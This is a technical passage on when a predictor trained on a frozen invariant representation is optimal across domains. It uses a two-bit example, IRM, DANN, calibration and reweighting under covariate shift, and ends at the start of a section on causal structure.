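# Training a Predictor on a Frozen Invariant Representation: When It Is Optimal in Every Domain

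## The two-stage method and what "best in every domain" means

Domain generalisation means training a predictor on data from several sources so that it also predicts well on data from a source unavailable during training. One common method has two stages. The developer first learns a representation of the inputs that should stay the same, in some specified sense, across sources, and freezes it. The developer then trains an ordinary predictor on top of this representation, using labelled data from the training sources.

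The need arises, for example, in screening for diabetic retinopathy, a disease in which diabetes damages the blood vessels of the retina. A nurse photographs the eye, and a neural network estimates the probability that the patient has the disease. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed such a system in eleven clinics across Thailand and found that local conditions affected its performance. Beede (2020), in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, reported that lighting varied among the clinics and changed the quality of the images. The system could reject blurred or dark photographs as "ungradable". Wang and Veitch (2022), who use the clinics as their running example in *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning*, also mention worn cameras and inconsistent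 use of dilating eye drops.

None of these factors causes retinopathy, but they can still correlate with it. Wang and Veitch suggest that the room light may stay on more often when a patient's eyesight is worse. Damaged vessels indicate the disease in any clinic, but a network trained on such photographs can learn to use brightness as a sign of illness, which fails in a clinic with different lighting habits.

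### The procedure

A domain is one source of data, here one clinic. Formally it is a joint distribution of inputs X (the photograph) and labels Y (ill or healthy), and the variable E records which domain a case comes from. The risk of a predictor f in domain e is its expected loss there:

Rₑ(f) = 𝔼[ℓ(f(X), Y) | E = e]

The loss ℓ can be the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, so its risk is the error rate. It can also depend on the squared distance between prediction and label. A representation is the output φ(X) of some function φ, such as the last hidden layer of a network. A head w takes φ(X) and outputs a prediction of Y, so the complete predictor is w(φ(X)).

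1. Learn φ on data from the training domains, using a technique designed to make φ(X) invariant.
2. Freeze φ.
3. Pool the labelled data of the training domains, compute φ(X) for each case, and choose the head ŵ with the lowest average loss.
4. In a new domain, predict the label of an input x by ŵ(φ(x)), without further training.

Researchers disagree about what "invariant" should require. Some methods make the distribution of φ(X) the same across domains, while others do this for the distribution of Y given φ(X). Wang and Veitch point out that such requirements often contradict one another.

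Minimising the average loss over pooled training data is ordinary training, known as empirical risk minimisation (ERM). If φ leaves X unchanged, the method reduces to ERM on the raw inputs, so any robustness the method adds must come from what φ removes.

*Chaos Is a LADDER* (2026) uses the two-stage method. It first trains two encoders with an auxiliary label classifier and several penalties, then freezes the encoders and fits its final classifiers on their representations.

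Other methods train φ and w together. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) proposed the best known of these, invariant risk minimisation (IRM). IRM minimises the summed training risks over all pairs of φ and w, subject to w being an optimal head on φ in each training domain. Under joint training, the prediction loss influences which parts of X the representation retains. With a frozen φ, the second-stage labelled data influence only the head. The head cannot recover information that φ has dropped, and fitting it cannot push φ towards background features that happen to predict the label in training. If φ(X) already contains such features, however, ERM will use them. *Why Invariance is Not Enough for Biomedical Domain Generalization* (2026) gives one comparison that favours freezing. Its proposed method trains on frozen features from a large pretrained model,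 while fine-tuning the whole model or only its decoder with an ordinary loss did not yield domain generalisation.

Theory usually assumes unlimited data, so that the average loss in each training domain equals the risk. Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015) note in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* that, in this limit, pooling the training domains and regressing Y on an invariant set of inputs gives exactly the conditional mean of Y. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) observe in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that, with finite samples, noise makes every correlation differ slightly between datasets, so in all likelihood no useful predictor is exactly invariant on the samples, even if one is invariant on the underlying distributions.

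### A two-bit example

Kamath and colleagues also supply a model small enough to check by hand. It abstracts Colored MNIST, a test by Arjovsky and colleagues in which images of handwritten digits are red or green and the colour correlates with the label. The label Y is +1 or −1 with equal chance. There are two inputs, each also +1 or −1:

- the shape bit X1, which stands for the digit and disagrees with Y with probability α = 0.25;
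- the colour bit X2, which disagrees with Y with probability β.

The errors in the two bits are independent given Y. Since α is the same in every domain, shape is a stable feature. Colour is unstable because β is 0.1 and 0.2 in the two training domains and 0.9 in the test domain, where the correlation between colour and Y is reversed.

ERM on both bits uses the pooled training data, in which colour is wrong in 15% of cases. The pair X1 = +1, X2 = +1 occurs with probability 0.75 × 0.85 = 0.6375 if Y is +1, and with probability 0.25 × 0.15 = 0.0375 if Y is −1. The mean of Y given this pair is (0.6375 − 0.0375) / (0.6375 + 0.0375) = 0.889, which is the prediction that minimises squared loss. For X1 = +1, X2 = −1, the mean is (0.1125 − 0.2125) / 0.325 = −0.308. Flipping both bits flips the sign of the prediction, which gives the values for the other two pairs. The prediction always has the same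 sign as the colour bit, because colour is wrong less often than shape in the training data.

A representation that keeps only shape, φ(X) = X1, leads to a different head. The mean of Y given X1 = +1 is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, so the shape-only predictor outputs 0.5 when X1 = +1 and −0.5 when X1 = −1.

Kamath and colleagues define square loss as half the squared difference between prediction and label. In the test domain, the ERM predictor gets the sign wrong 90% of the time and has a square loss of 0.985. The shape-only predictor gets it wrong 25% of the time and has a loss of 0.375. Always predicting 0 gives a loss of 0.5, which is also lower than ERM's. The table also includes the other domains, a domain with β = 0.5, and the full-input optimum, which is the lowest-risk predictor for one domain among those that can use all of X.

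| Domain | Error: ERM | Error: shape-only | Error: full-input optimum | Square loss: ERM | Square loss: shape-only | Square loss: full-input optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.1 (training) | 10% | 25% | 10% | 0.167 | 0.375 | 0.161 |
| β = 0.2 (training) | 20% | 25% | 20% | 0.269 | 0.375 | 0.264 |
| β = 0.5 | 50% | 25% | 25% | 0.576 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| β = 0.9 (test) | 90% | 25% | 10% | 0.985 | 0.375 | 0.161 |

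ERM looks clearly better on the training domains, and it stays better on square loss until β reaches about 0.30. A developer who compares the two predictors on held-out data from the training domains will choose the wrong one for the test domain.

### Three standards of optimality

"Optimal in every domain" can mean at least three things, and the shape-only predictor does not satisfy all of them.

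The weakest reading takes the representation as given. Under this best-head standard, the frozen head ŵ must do as well in each domain as a head trained on the same φ with unlimited data from that very domain. The gap between the two is the excess risk of ŵ:

Rₑ(ŵ∘φ) − min over w of Rₑ(w∘φ)

The standard requires excess risk to be zero in every domain. Arjovsky and colleagues define φ as invariant if a single head on it is optimal in all domains. Wang and Veitch call a risk minimiser in all domains a reasonable ideal of robustness. The shape-only head always meets the standard because shape agrees with the label 75% of the time whatever β is, so the best way to use X1 is the same in every domain. If φ keeps both bits, the head from the training domains errs in 90% of test cases. A head trained in the test domain on the same two bits would reverse the colour code and err in 10%, so the first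 head's excess risk is 80 percentage points.

A predictor with zero excess risk may still not be useful, because the best-head standard does not specify how much information φ should retain. A constant representation, which discards all of X, also has one head that is optimal in every domain, but in the two-bit example that head is wrong half the time. Arjovsky and colleagues make the same point about regression on an empty set of features, which is invariant but has little predictive power.

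Under a much stronger reading, the predictor must match the full-input optimum of each domain. In the two-bit example, that optimum follows the most reliable signal, which is the colour if β is below 0.25, the opposite of the colour if β is above 0.75, and the shape in between. Its error rate is the smallest of 0.25, β and 1 − β. For 0-1 loss, shape alone therefore meets this standard only when β lies between 0.25 and 0.75. At β = 0.9, its error rate is 15 percentage points higher than the optimum's. Square loss is stricter because it depends on the size of the prediction as well as its sign. At β = 0.4, the optimum always agrees in sign with shape, but it uses colour to adjust the size of its prediction and reaches a loss of 0.364, compared with 0.375 for shape alone. For square loss, shape alone matches the full-input optimum only at β = 0.5.

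No fixed predictor can meet the full-input standard in both the training and test domains, because the best rule at β = 0.1 follows the colour and the best rule at β = 0.9 reverses it. Getting closer to that standard requires some information about the new domain, such as a few labelled cases.

The worst-case standard falls between these two in strictness. Under it, a predictor is optimal if no other function of X has a lower maximum risk over a family of domains. Arjovsky and colleagues state the goal of generalising to new domains in this form. Unlike the best-head standard, it penalises a representation that drops useful stable information. A single predictor can also meet it, which is not possible under the full-input standard.

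### Why shape alone has the smallest worst-case risk

Suppose the family contains all values of β between 0 and 1. The shape-only predictor is wrong 25% of the time in each of these domains, so its worst-case error is 25%. No predictor can have a lower worst-case error, because at β = 0.5 the colour is random and unrelated to both the label and the shape. Only shape gives information about Y in that domain, so every predictor has an error of at least 25% there.

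The domain β = 0.5 does not have to occur. For a fixed predictor, the error rate is a straight-line function of β, because β only sets the proportion of cases with the wrong colour. The average of the errors at β and 1 − β therefore equals the error at 0.5, which is at least 25%. If a predictor beats shape at β = 0.1, it does worse than shape at β = 0.9 by at least as much. ERM's error is 15 percentage points lower than shape's at β = 0.1 and 65 points higher at β = 0.9.

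Rojas-Carulla and colleagues proved the general result that later work builds on. They consider a subset of the inputs given which Y has the same distribution in all domains. Subject to a technical condition on densities, the conditional mean of Y given this subset minimises the largest squared error over all domains that share this conditional distribution. This family of domains is very large and always includes some in which the remaining inputs carry no information.

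Koyama and Yamaguchi (2020), in *When can we formulate the Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem as an invariance problem?*, study how large the family of domains must be. Their "controllability condition" applies to any invariant feature h(X), including nonlinear functions of an image. It requires that for each domain the family also contains a modified version in which X is no more informative about Y than h(X) alone. If this holds, the predictor based on h(X) is worst-case optimal. For example, a photographer who has taken a picture of a dog on grass can photograph the same dog in a studio, with the same wind and light, in front of a green screen. The dog looks the same, but the background is now uninformative. In the two-bit example, the studio corresponds to resetting β to 0.5.

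Koyama and Yamaguchi also explain how the argument fails when the family of domains is too small or too large. If the family only contains animals in their natural habitat, the background always helps, and a predictor that ignores it is not optimal. The same happens in the two-bit example if β never exceeds 0.2, because predicting from colour then has a worst-case error of 20%, which is lower than the error from shape. If the family is so large that it includes complete darkness, the animal's appearance no longer predicts the label as before, and no reasonable solution exists. A similar problem can arise in clinics when a retinal photograph is too dark to show the vessels. A claim of worst-case optimality is therefore incomplete without a statement of which domains are included.

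Some families of domains that seem broad still lack the domains the argument needs. *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (Kühne, Schur and Peters, 2026) studies domains that arise from interventions on some of the inputs in a causal model. Its predictor uses the "stable blanket", an invariant subset of inputs that captures as much information about Y as possible. The paper proves that this predictor is worst-case optimal among all predictors if each domain has a counterpart in the family with the same distribution of these stable inputs, but where the intervened inputs and their descendants add no information about Y.

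They also give an example where no such counterpart exists. The label is 0 or 1 with equal chance, and an intervention can change how the input X2 is generated. The input X1 equals the label when X2 = 0, but is flipped with probability p < 1/2 when X2 = 1. The stable blanket is empty, so the invariant predictor always outputs 1/2, with an expected squared error of 1/4. A better predictor copies X1 when X2 = 0 and assigns probability 1 − p to the value of X1 when X2 = 1. Its expected squared error is at most p(1 − p) in every domain, which is 0.09 for p = 0.1. The interventions can make X1 somewhat less reliable but not useless, and a predictor restricted to invariant inputs cannot use it.

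The worst case may not be the right thing to worry about. ERM's error rate, averaged over any collection of two-bit domains, is the average β. If most clinics resemble the training clinics and the average stays below 0.25, ERM makes fewer mistakes overall. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues find that the better predictor also depends on the distribution of domains in a linear Gaussian model, where the coefficient relating an unstable input to Y varies randomly between domains. When the coefficients centre on zero, the invariant predictor has the lower average error on new domains. When they centre on another value, its average error is lower only if they vary enough.

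The worst case matters more when people respond to the predictor. Kühne and colleagues describe an insurer that prices car policies from the number of safety features and the colour of the car. Customers can choose another colour to lower their premium without changing their chance of an accident. The worst-case risk bounds the insurer's risk whatever the customers are trying to achieve. In a related experiment with a light tunnel, a physical device with several sensors, an opponent chose among 49 settings to lower the average prediction. The opponent succeeded only against the predictor that used all the variables, which also had the highest error when the opponent had a wide choice of settings.

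### When IRM finds a worst-case optimal predictor

All these results assume that someone already has the right invariant feature. Toyota and Fukumizu (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Optimality of Invariant Risk Minimization*, ask whether solving the IRM problem on the training domains is enough to obtain it. In their setting X1 and X2 are real vectors, and the family consists of every distribution with one fixed conditional distribution of Y given X1. The distribution of X1 is free, and X2 may depend on X1 and Y in any way. They minimise the summed training risks over continuous heads and over continuous representations for which the distribution of Y given φ(X) is the same in all training domains. Each solution has the smallest possible worst-case risk among all predictors if the following conditions hold:

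- every representation that is invariant across the training domains is also invariant across the whole family;
- the training domains together cover all values of X1;
- φ(X) has at least as many dimensions as X1;
- for squared loss, Y given X1 has a continuous density, and for cross-entropy loss, at least two labels are possible at each value of X1.

One of the two facts used in the proof generalizes the β = 0.5 argument. For any domain, Toyota and Fukumizu construct another with the same joint distribution of X1 and Y but with X2 drawn independently. The conditional mean of Y given X1 has the lowest possible squared error in the constructed domain, and its risk is the same in both domains.

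The other fact is that a representation that is invariant across the whole family can depend only on X1. Suppose φ gave different outputs for two values of X2 with X1 fixed. The family contains a domain where one of these values occurs only with a particular label, and another domain where it never occurs with that label. The same output of φ would make that label certain in the first domain and impossible in the second, which contradicts invariance. In the two-bit example, these domains are β = 0 and β = 1.

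The theorem concerns joint training, but it also applies to a frozen representation φ taken from an exact solution. The head in that solution already minimises the training risk on φ, so refitting a head of the same class can only produce another solution of the same problem, and the guarantee covers all solutions.

The first condition is the hard one to meet. Toyota and Fukumizu acknowledge that it does not hold in general and that nobody has found sufficient conditions for it in their setting. For the two-bit example, Kamath and colleagues show that any two domains with different β are enough to identify all the invariant predictors, if the head can be any function. (The theorem does not strictly cover binary inputs, but the same reasoning applies.) There is no such guarantee with real training data. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues stress that a developer can test invariance across the training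 domains but cannot use those data to test whether it extends to the test domain. The theorem also assumes an exact solution of the IRM problem. The practical version, IRMv1, replaces the constraint on the head with a gradient penalty, so the theorem does not cover it.

### Optimal everywhere, but not equally accurate

The shape-only predictor happens to have the same loss in every two-bit domain, but invariance doesn't require this. Invariance means that the best prediction for a given value of φ(X) is the same in every domain. Prediction can still be harder in some domains than in others, so the loss can differ.

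A regression example from Arjovsky and colleagues illustrates this. Y equals X1 plus noise, and the variance of the noise is 10 in one training domain and 20 in the other. Predicting Y by X1 is the best use of X1 in both domains, so the excess risk is zero in both, although the mean squared error is 10 in the first and 20 in the second. Kühne and colleagues note that even if the noise given X1 follows the same law in every domain, the risk can change with the distribution of X1, because some values of X1 may leave more uncertainty about Y than others. The risk is constant only in special cases, such as when the noise is additive, independent of X1 and has a fixed variance. A drop in accuracy in a new clinic is therefore not by itself evidence that the head is no longer optimal for its representation.

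Kamath and colleagues show that unequal losses can also lead IRM to the wrong choice. In their example, X1 and X2 each take the values −1, 0 and 1. In every domain, the best prediction from X1 alone is 0.3·X1, and the best prediction from X2 alone is 0.3·X2. Both features are therefore invariant, but no invariant predictor uses both. X2 equals 0, and so gives no information about the label, with probability 1/3 + 2θ, where the parameter θ ranges from −1/6 to 1/3. The predictor based on X1 has a square loss of 0.47 for every θ, while the predictor based on X2 has a square loss of 0.47 + 0.09·θ.

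If θ is negative in all training domains, X2 is the more informative feature in them, and IRM selects it. In a domain with θ close to 1/3, X2 is almost always 0 and the loss approaches 0.5, the same as for a constant prediction of 0. X1 has the smaller worst-case loss, but a developer can't tell this from the training risks. The result is consistent with Toyota and Fukumizu's theorem, whose first condition fails here. The theorem requires invariance across all distributions that share the law of Y given X1, and the relation between X2 and Y changes in many of these. X2 is invariant only across Kamath and colleagues' training domains. A developer who froze X2 as the representation would therefore have the wrong feature, even though the head trained on it would have zero excess risk in every domain of the example.

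## What different kinds of invariance guarantee for the head

Under IRM, a representation is invariant if the same head on it is optimal in every training domain. In other methods, "invariant" refers to conditions on probability distributions, and not all of these conditions ensure that a head fitted in one domain is also optimal in another.

### Four definitions

Write Pₑ for probabilities in domain e, z for a value of φ(X), and ⊥ for "is independent of". Wang and Veitch include these four conditions in their classification of methods:

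- Marginal invariance, φ(X) ⊥ E: the distribution Pₑ(z) of the representation is the same in every domain.
- Label-conditional invariance, φ(X) ⊥ E given Y: for each label y, the distribution Pₑ(z | y) is the same in every domain.
- Sufficiency, Y ⊥ E given φ(X): for each value z, the distribution Pₑ(y | z) of the label is the same in every domain.
- Risk-minimiser invariance: some head w has the lowest risk Rₑ(w∘φ) in every domain, among all heads of a given class and for a given loss.

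The best-known method for marginal invariance is the domain-adversarial neural network (DANN), which *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) describes as a game between two networks. One network computes φ(X), and the other, the discriminator, predicts from φ(X) which domain a case comes from. Training adjusts φ so that the discriminator fails and a head on φ(X) predicts the labels of a source domain. DANN is a method for domain adaptation, where the developer also has unlabelled inputs from the target domain.

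Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*, aim for label-conditional invariance, which they call generalized label shift. They cannot compare Pₑ(z | y) directly without target labels, so they estimate how frequent each label is in the target domain, reweight the source cases to match, and train φ so that the reweighted source and the target have the same distribution of φ(X). Label-conditional invariance implies that these distributions match. The match implies label-conditional invariance if cases with different labels occupy separate regions of the representation and these regions are the same in both domains.

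For sufficiency, *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* (Wald, Feder and colleagues, 2021) trains a classifier to be calibrated in every training domain. A classifier is calibrated if 90% of the cases to which it assigns a probability of 0.9 have the label in question, and likewise for every other probability.

IRM is designed to achieve risk-minimiser invariance, as is the method in *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2020). The latter gives each training domain its own head, predicts with the average of the heads, and updates each head in turn to lower the risk in its own domain. If the class of heads is closed under addition and scaling, the states in which no update to a single head lowers its domain's risk correspond exactly to the invariant predictors.

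The two-bit example distinguishes most of these conditions. The table compares the domains β = 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 under square loss with an unrestricted head.

| Representation | Marginal | Label-conditional | Sufficiency | Risk-minimiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape, X1 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Colour, X2 | yes | no | no | no |
| Both bits | no | no | no | no |
| Whether the bits agree, X1·X2 | no | no | yes | yes |
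| A constant | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Colour satisfies marginal invariance because it is +1 in half of the cases whatever β is. The two bits agree with probability 0.75 − 0.5β, which is 70%, 65% and 30% in the three domains, and this probability is the same for both labels. Whether the bits agree therefore gives information about the domain but not the label, and the best prediction from it is always 0.

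### Why the conditions can contradict one another

If the label frequencies are equal across domains, label-conditional invariance is the strongest of the four. The pair (φ(X), Y) then has the same joint distribution in every domain, so all the other conditions follow. If the label frequencies differ, the three distributional conditions conflict in pairs:

- Marginal invariance and sufficiency cannot both hold. The frequency of label y is the sum of P(y | z)·P(z) over all z, so if both factors were the same in every domain, the label frequencies would be too.
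- With two labels, marginal and label-conditional invariance can both hold only for a representation that is useless for prediction. The difference in Pₑ(z) between two domains equals the difference in the frequency of one label times the difference between P(z | y) for the two labels. For the product to be zero, z must be equally likely under both labels.
- Label-conditional invariance and sufficiency can both hold only if φ(X) determines the label. By Bayes' rule, the odds of one label against the other at z are a fixed likelihood ratio times the odds of the labels in the domain. The result changes with the domain unless the likelihood ratio is zero or infinite.

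A small change to the two-bit example illustrates the conflict between label-conditional invariance and sufficiency. Suppose that in a new domain X1 is +1 in 80% of cases instead of 50%, but shape still agrees with the label in 75% of cases at either value of X1. Sufficiency holds for φ(X) = X1. The label is now +1 in 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 65% of cases, and the share of these with X1 = +1 rises from 75% to 0.60/0.65 = 92%, so label-conditional invariance fails. If X1 and Y exchange roles in this calculation, label-conditional invariance holds and sufficiency fails. The causal structure of the problem determines which case is more realistic.

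Arjovsky and colleagues give a general version. They take a discrete input X and a noisy binary label whose relation to X is the same in two domains, so only the distribution of X differs. A representation that keeps all of X satisfies sufficiency, but for almost every pair of input distributions, only a constant representation satisfies label-conditional matching. A developer who enforces label-conditional matching instead of sufficiency can therefore lose the features that would have transferred.

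### Sufficiency keeps an unrestricted head optimal

Suppose that sufficiency holds and that the head can be any function of z. The risk of a head w in domain e is

Rₑ(w∘φ) = Σ_z Pₑ(z) · Σ_y P(y | z) · ℓ(w(z), y)

with integrals instead of sums if the variables are continuous. The factor P(y | z) has no subscript e because sufficiency makes it the same in every domain. An unrestricted head can take any output at each z without affecting its outputs elsewhere. The risk is therefore lowest when w(z) minimises the inner sum at every z separately. The inner sum does not depend on the domain, so the same outputs are optimal everywhere. The domain enters only through Pₑ(z), which determines how much each value of z contributes to the total.

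With unlimited data, the method's second stage finds this head, because pooling the training domains leaves P(y | z) unchanged. The proof does not cover values of z that never occur in training, because no data determine w(z) there.

The argument works for any loss function, whereas risk-minimiser invariance is specific to one. For squared error and cross-entropy, Arjovsky and colleagues note that it is equivalent to Y having the same mean given φ(X) in every domain, at the values of φ(X) that the domains share. For a binary label, the mean determines the whole distribution, so the condition is equivalent to sufficiency. For other labels it is weaker. In the regression example with noise variances of 10 and 20, Y has the same mean given X1 in both domains but not the same distribution. If the noise is Gaussian, the best head for predicting the 90th percentile of Y adds 4.1 to X1 in one domain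 and 5.7 in the other.

The condition is even weaker with 0-1 loss, because it only requires the best classifications to agree across domains. In the two training domains of the two-bit example, colour predicts the label correctly 90% and 80% of the time, so the best classifier based on colour alone follows the colour in both. A developer who checks only for this agreement would accept colour as invariant.

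Calibration would reveal the difference. A head trained on colour with the pooled data assigns a probability of 0.85 to the label that matches the colour, but that label's true frequency is 0.90 in one domain and 0.80 in the other. Wald and colleagues explain their method with a similar example, in which a classifier outputs 0.9 for a group of patients, but the true rate of illness is 0.85 in one hospital and 0.95 in another. Such a classifier probably relies on an unstable correlation.

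Wald and colleagues also prove that calibration and sufficiency are nearly equivalent for a binary classifier f. If f is calibrated in all training domains, the mean of Y given f(X) is the same in all of them. Conversely, if this mean is the same in all of them, there is a function g such that g(f(X)) is calibrated in every training domain and has no higher squared error than f(X) in any of them. A classifier that always outputs the overall label frequency can also be calibrated, so they combine their calibration penalty with an ordinary loss.

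Calibration is a property of the output f(X), not of the layers beneath it, so the guarantee depends on what the developer freezes. A network may keep both shape and colour in its last hidden layer and still compute a calibrated output from shape alone. If the developer freezes this hidden layer and fits a new head by ERM, the new head will use colour. The proof covers a new head only if the head's input is f(X). The same caution applies to IRMv1, because its penalty treats the whole predictor as the representation.

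### Marginal invariance does not keep the head optimal

Zhao and colleagues constructed an example in which marginal invariance holds perfectly and the head fails completely. The input is a single number x:

- In the source domain, x is uniform between −1 and 0. The label is 1 if x is above −1/2 and 0 otherwise.
- In the target domain, x is uniform between 1 and 2. The label is 1 if x is below 3/2 and 0 otherwise.

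Predicting 1 when x lies between −1/2 and 3/2, and 0 otherwise, classifies both domains without error. Suppose the representation φ adds 1 to x in the source domain and subtracts 1 from x in the target domain. (A single function can do this, because the sign of x reveals the domain.) Then φ(X) is uniform between 0 and 1 in both domains, so no discriminator can tell them apart. However, the label is 1 when φ(x) is above 1/2 in the source, but when it is below 1/2 in the target. Whatever a head predicts at a given value z of φ(X) is therefore right in one domain and wrong in the other. Any head's error rates in the two domains sum to 1, so a head with no errors in the source is wrong about every case in the target.

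A head trained on the raw input would have done better. If it learns the threshold x > −1/2 from the source, it predicts 1 throughout the target and is wrong half the time.

The example shows a gap in a well-known argument for marginal matching. Ben-David and colleagues had proved that the target error is at most the sum of the source error, a distance between the two input distributions, and the smallest total error that any single predictor achieves on the two domains. Developers of matching methods reduced the first two terms and treated the third as a small constant, but the third also depends on the representation, and here φ raises it from 0 to 1. Zhao and colleagues replace it with the disagreement between the labelling rules of the two domains, which must also be small in the space of φ(X).

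Marginal matching can fail even when one labelling rule holds in every domain. The rules in the previous example arguably differ before φ is applied, at least if each is extended to all values of x, but Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019), in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, give an example with a single rule. Their input is a point in a square centred on the origin, and the label is 1 if the vertical coordinate is positive. Source points lie only in the upper left and lower right quarters, and target points only in the other two. Each coordinate on its own has the same distribution in both domains and classifies the source perfectly, because the horizontal coordinate is negative exactly when the vertical one is positive. A head trained in the source on the vertical coordinate also classifies the target perfectly, but one trained on the horizontal coordinate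 gets every target case wrong. Neither the source labels nor the unlabelled target inputs reveal which coordinate to use.

Even when P(y | x) is the same in every domain, the label distribution given the representation z = φ(x), Pₑ(y | z), can differ between domains. At a given z, it is the average of P(y | x) over all inputs x that φ maps to z, weighted by how often each x occurs in the domain. If φ merges inputs with different labels, a change in these frequencies changes the average.

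In the two-bit example, colour corresponds to the horizontal coordinate. For any head that uses only colour, the errors at β = 0.1 and β = 0.9 sum to 1. Marginal invariance allows a representation to keep either shape or colour but not both, because how often they agree depends on the domain. Colour has the lower training error, so combining marginal matching with a prediction loss favours colour.

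Zhao and colleagues also trained DANN on pairs of datasets of handwritten digits and house numbers. Target accuracy rose within the first ten iterations and then declined slowly, while source accuracy kept rising. They attribute the decline to the datasets' different label frequencies. This explanation fits their theory, but the curves alone do not rule out other effects of long training.

### Label-conditional invariance leaves one gap

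If Pₑ(z | y) is the same in every domain, Bayes' rule gives

Pₑ(y | z) = P(z | y) · Pₑ(y) / Σ_y′ P(z | y′) · Pₑ(y′)

Only the label frequencies Pₑ(y) can vary on the right-hand side. If they are equal across domains, sufficiency follows and the head stays optimal. Otherwise, the best head generally changes, which Wang and Veitch describe as essentially the only thing that can go wrong. The risk in a new domain is the training risk with each case weighted by its label's new frequency divided by its old one, so a small change in the frequencies can cause only a small loss of optimality.

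Unlike sufficiency, label-conditional invariance also guarantees that, for any head, the probability of each prediction given the true label is the same in every domain. Tachet des Combes and colleagues deduce that the errors in the source and target domains sum to at most twice the largest error rate for any single label in the source. A developer can measure this rate from source data. The bound limits how badly the head can do, but if some label becomes much more common, the head can stop being the best one even though its error rate for each label is unchanged.

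Tachet des Combes and colleagues point out that a perfect classifier always satisfies label-conditional invariance but violates marginal invariance when label frequencies differ between domains. They modified DANN and two related methods to allow for unequal label frequencies. In their experiments, the modified versions outperformed the originals, by a wide margin where the frequencies differed most.

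### A restricted head can fail under exact sufficiency

The proof for sufficiency assumed that training can set the head's output at each value of z separately. This is not possible with a linear head, a common choice on frozen features, because changing its slope to fit one value changes its outputs at the others. The best linear fit therefore depends on how often each value occurs.

Let φ(X) take the values 0, 1 and 2. In every domain, the mean of Y given φ(X) is φ(X)² and the noise around this mean has the same distribution, so sufficiency holds exactly. The three values have probabilities 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10 in domain A, and 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45 in domain B.

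Under squared error, the best linear head with an intercept has a slope equal to the covariance of φ(X) and φ(X)² divided by the variance of φ(X). This slope is 0.6975/0.4275 = 1.63 in domain A and 1.0125/0.4275 = 2.37 in domain B. The line is steeper in B because more cases lie where φ(X)² rises fastest. The errors in the table are mean squared differences between the head's predictions and the true mean φ(X)², so they exclude the noise in Y.

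| Head | Slope | Intercept | Error in A | Error in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, fitted in A | 1.63 | −0.21 | 0.189 | 0.488 |
| Linear, fitted in B | 2.37 | −0.95 | 0.488 | 0.189 |
| Linear, fitted on A and B pooled equally | 2.00 | −0.45 | 0.248 | 0.248 |
| Unrestricted | – | – | 0 | 0 |

The linear head from A has an excess risk of 0.299 over the best linear head in B. Pooling does not help, because the pooled head is optimal in neither domain. More data from the same domains would not help either, since the calculation already assumes unlimited data.

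Label-conditional invariance with equal label frequencies would have prevented this failure. Together, these conditions make the joint distribution of φ(X) and Y the same in every domain, so any head, restricted or not, has the same risk in all of them. Sufficiency lets the distribution of φ(X) vary across domains, and the best restricted head can depend on that distribution.

Ahuja and colleagues note that the set of invariant predictors depends on the class of heads. In the example above, φ is invariant for unrestricted heads but not for linear ones. A representation can also be invariant for linear heads but not for unrestricted ones. Suppose φ(X) is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the mean of Y is φ(X) + c·(φ(X)² − 2/3), where c is 1 in one domain and −1 in the other. The added term has mean zero and is uncorrelated with φ(X), so the best linear head has slope 1 and intercept 0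 in both domains. An unrestricted head fitted in the first domain also learns the added term, which has the opposite sign in the second domain and causes an excess squared error of 0.89 there. A developer who has established invariance for linear heads in the first stage should therefore test it again before using a more flexible head in the second.

### Reweighting as a reply

Statisticians knew about the restricted-head problem long before they applied it to learned representations. If φ(X) is treated as the input, sufficiency is the covariate shift assumption that the distribution of the input changes but the distribution of the label given the input does not. A model is misspecified if its class does not contain the true relationship, as when a line is fitted to a quadratic function.

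*Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000) proved that, for a misspecified model and a large sample, it is best to weight each training case by the density of its input in the target population divided by its density in the training data. For a correctly specified model, equal weights are best. In the linear example, a developer with data from A who wants a head for B would weight cases with value 0 by 0.22, those with value 1 by 1, and those with value 2 by 4.5. The weighted data have the same proportion of each value as domain B, and the fitted slope is 2.37.

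Flexible models can reduce the need for weights without removing it. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues, 2023) studies kernel ridge regression, which ranges from linear models to very flexible ones. With equal weights, the fitted function converges to the best approximation for the training distribution, and with density-ratio weights it converges to the best approximation for the test distribution. The two coincide if the model class contains the true function. Even a flexible class may not contain it, for example if all its functions are smooth and the true one has a jump. Gogolashvili and colleagues suggest that very large models are robust to covariate shift because their capacity brings them close to containing the true function, but a linear head on a few frozen features lacks that capacity.

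Weighting reduces the effective sample size. In the linear example, the cases with φ(X) = 2 make up 10% of the data from A but receive 45% of the total weight. By the usual formula, which divides the squared sum of the weights by the sum of their squares, 1,000 weighted cases are equivalent to about 400 unweighted ones. *Near-Optimal Linear Regression under Distribution Shift* (2021) also warns that, for linear models, the weighted estimator is unbiased but its variance can become very large where the density ratio does.

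One compromise is to cap the weights, which Gogolashvili and colleagues show can speed up convergence if the developer chooses the cap well. Another is to average over estimators with different degrees of weighting, as Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026) do in *Handling covariate shift by model averaging*. If the model is misspecified, their average performs as well in large samples as the best possible combination of the candidates. A suitable penalty makes the average concentrate close to ordinary least squares when the model is correctly specified.

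All these methods need the distribution of φ(X) in the new domain, and therefore at least some unlabelled inputs from it. A developer who must fix the head before seeing the new domain has no such inputs, but can still make the head more flexible. In the linear example, adding φ(X)² as a second input to the linear head makes it exact in both domains, and no weights are needed.

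## How causal structure decides whether the head transfers

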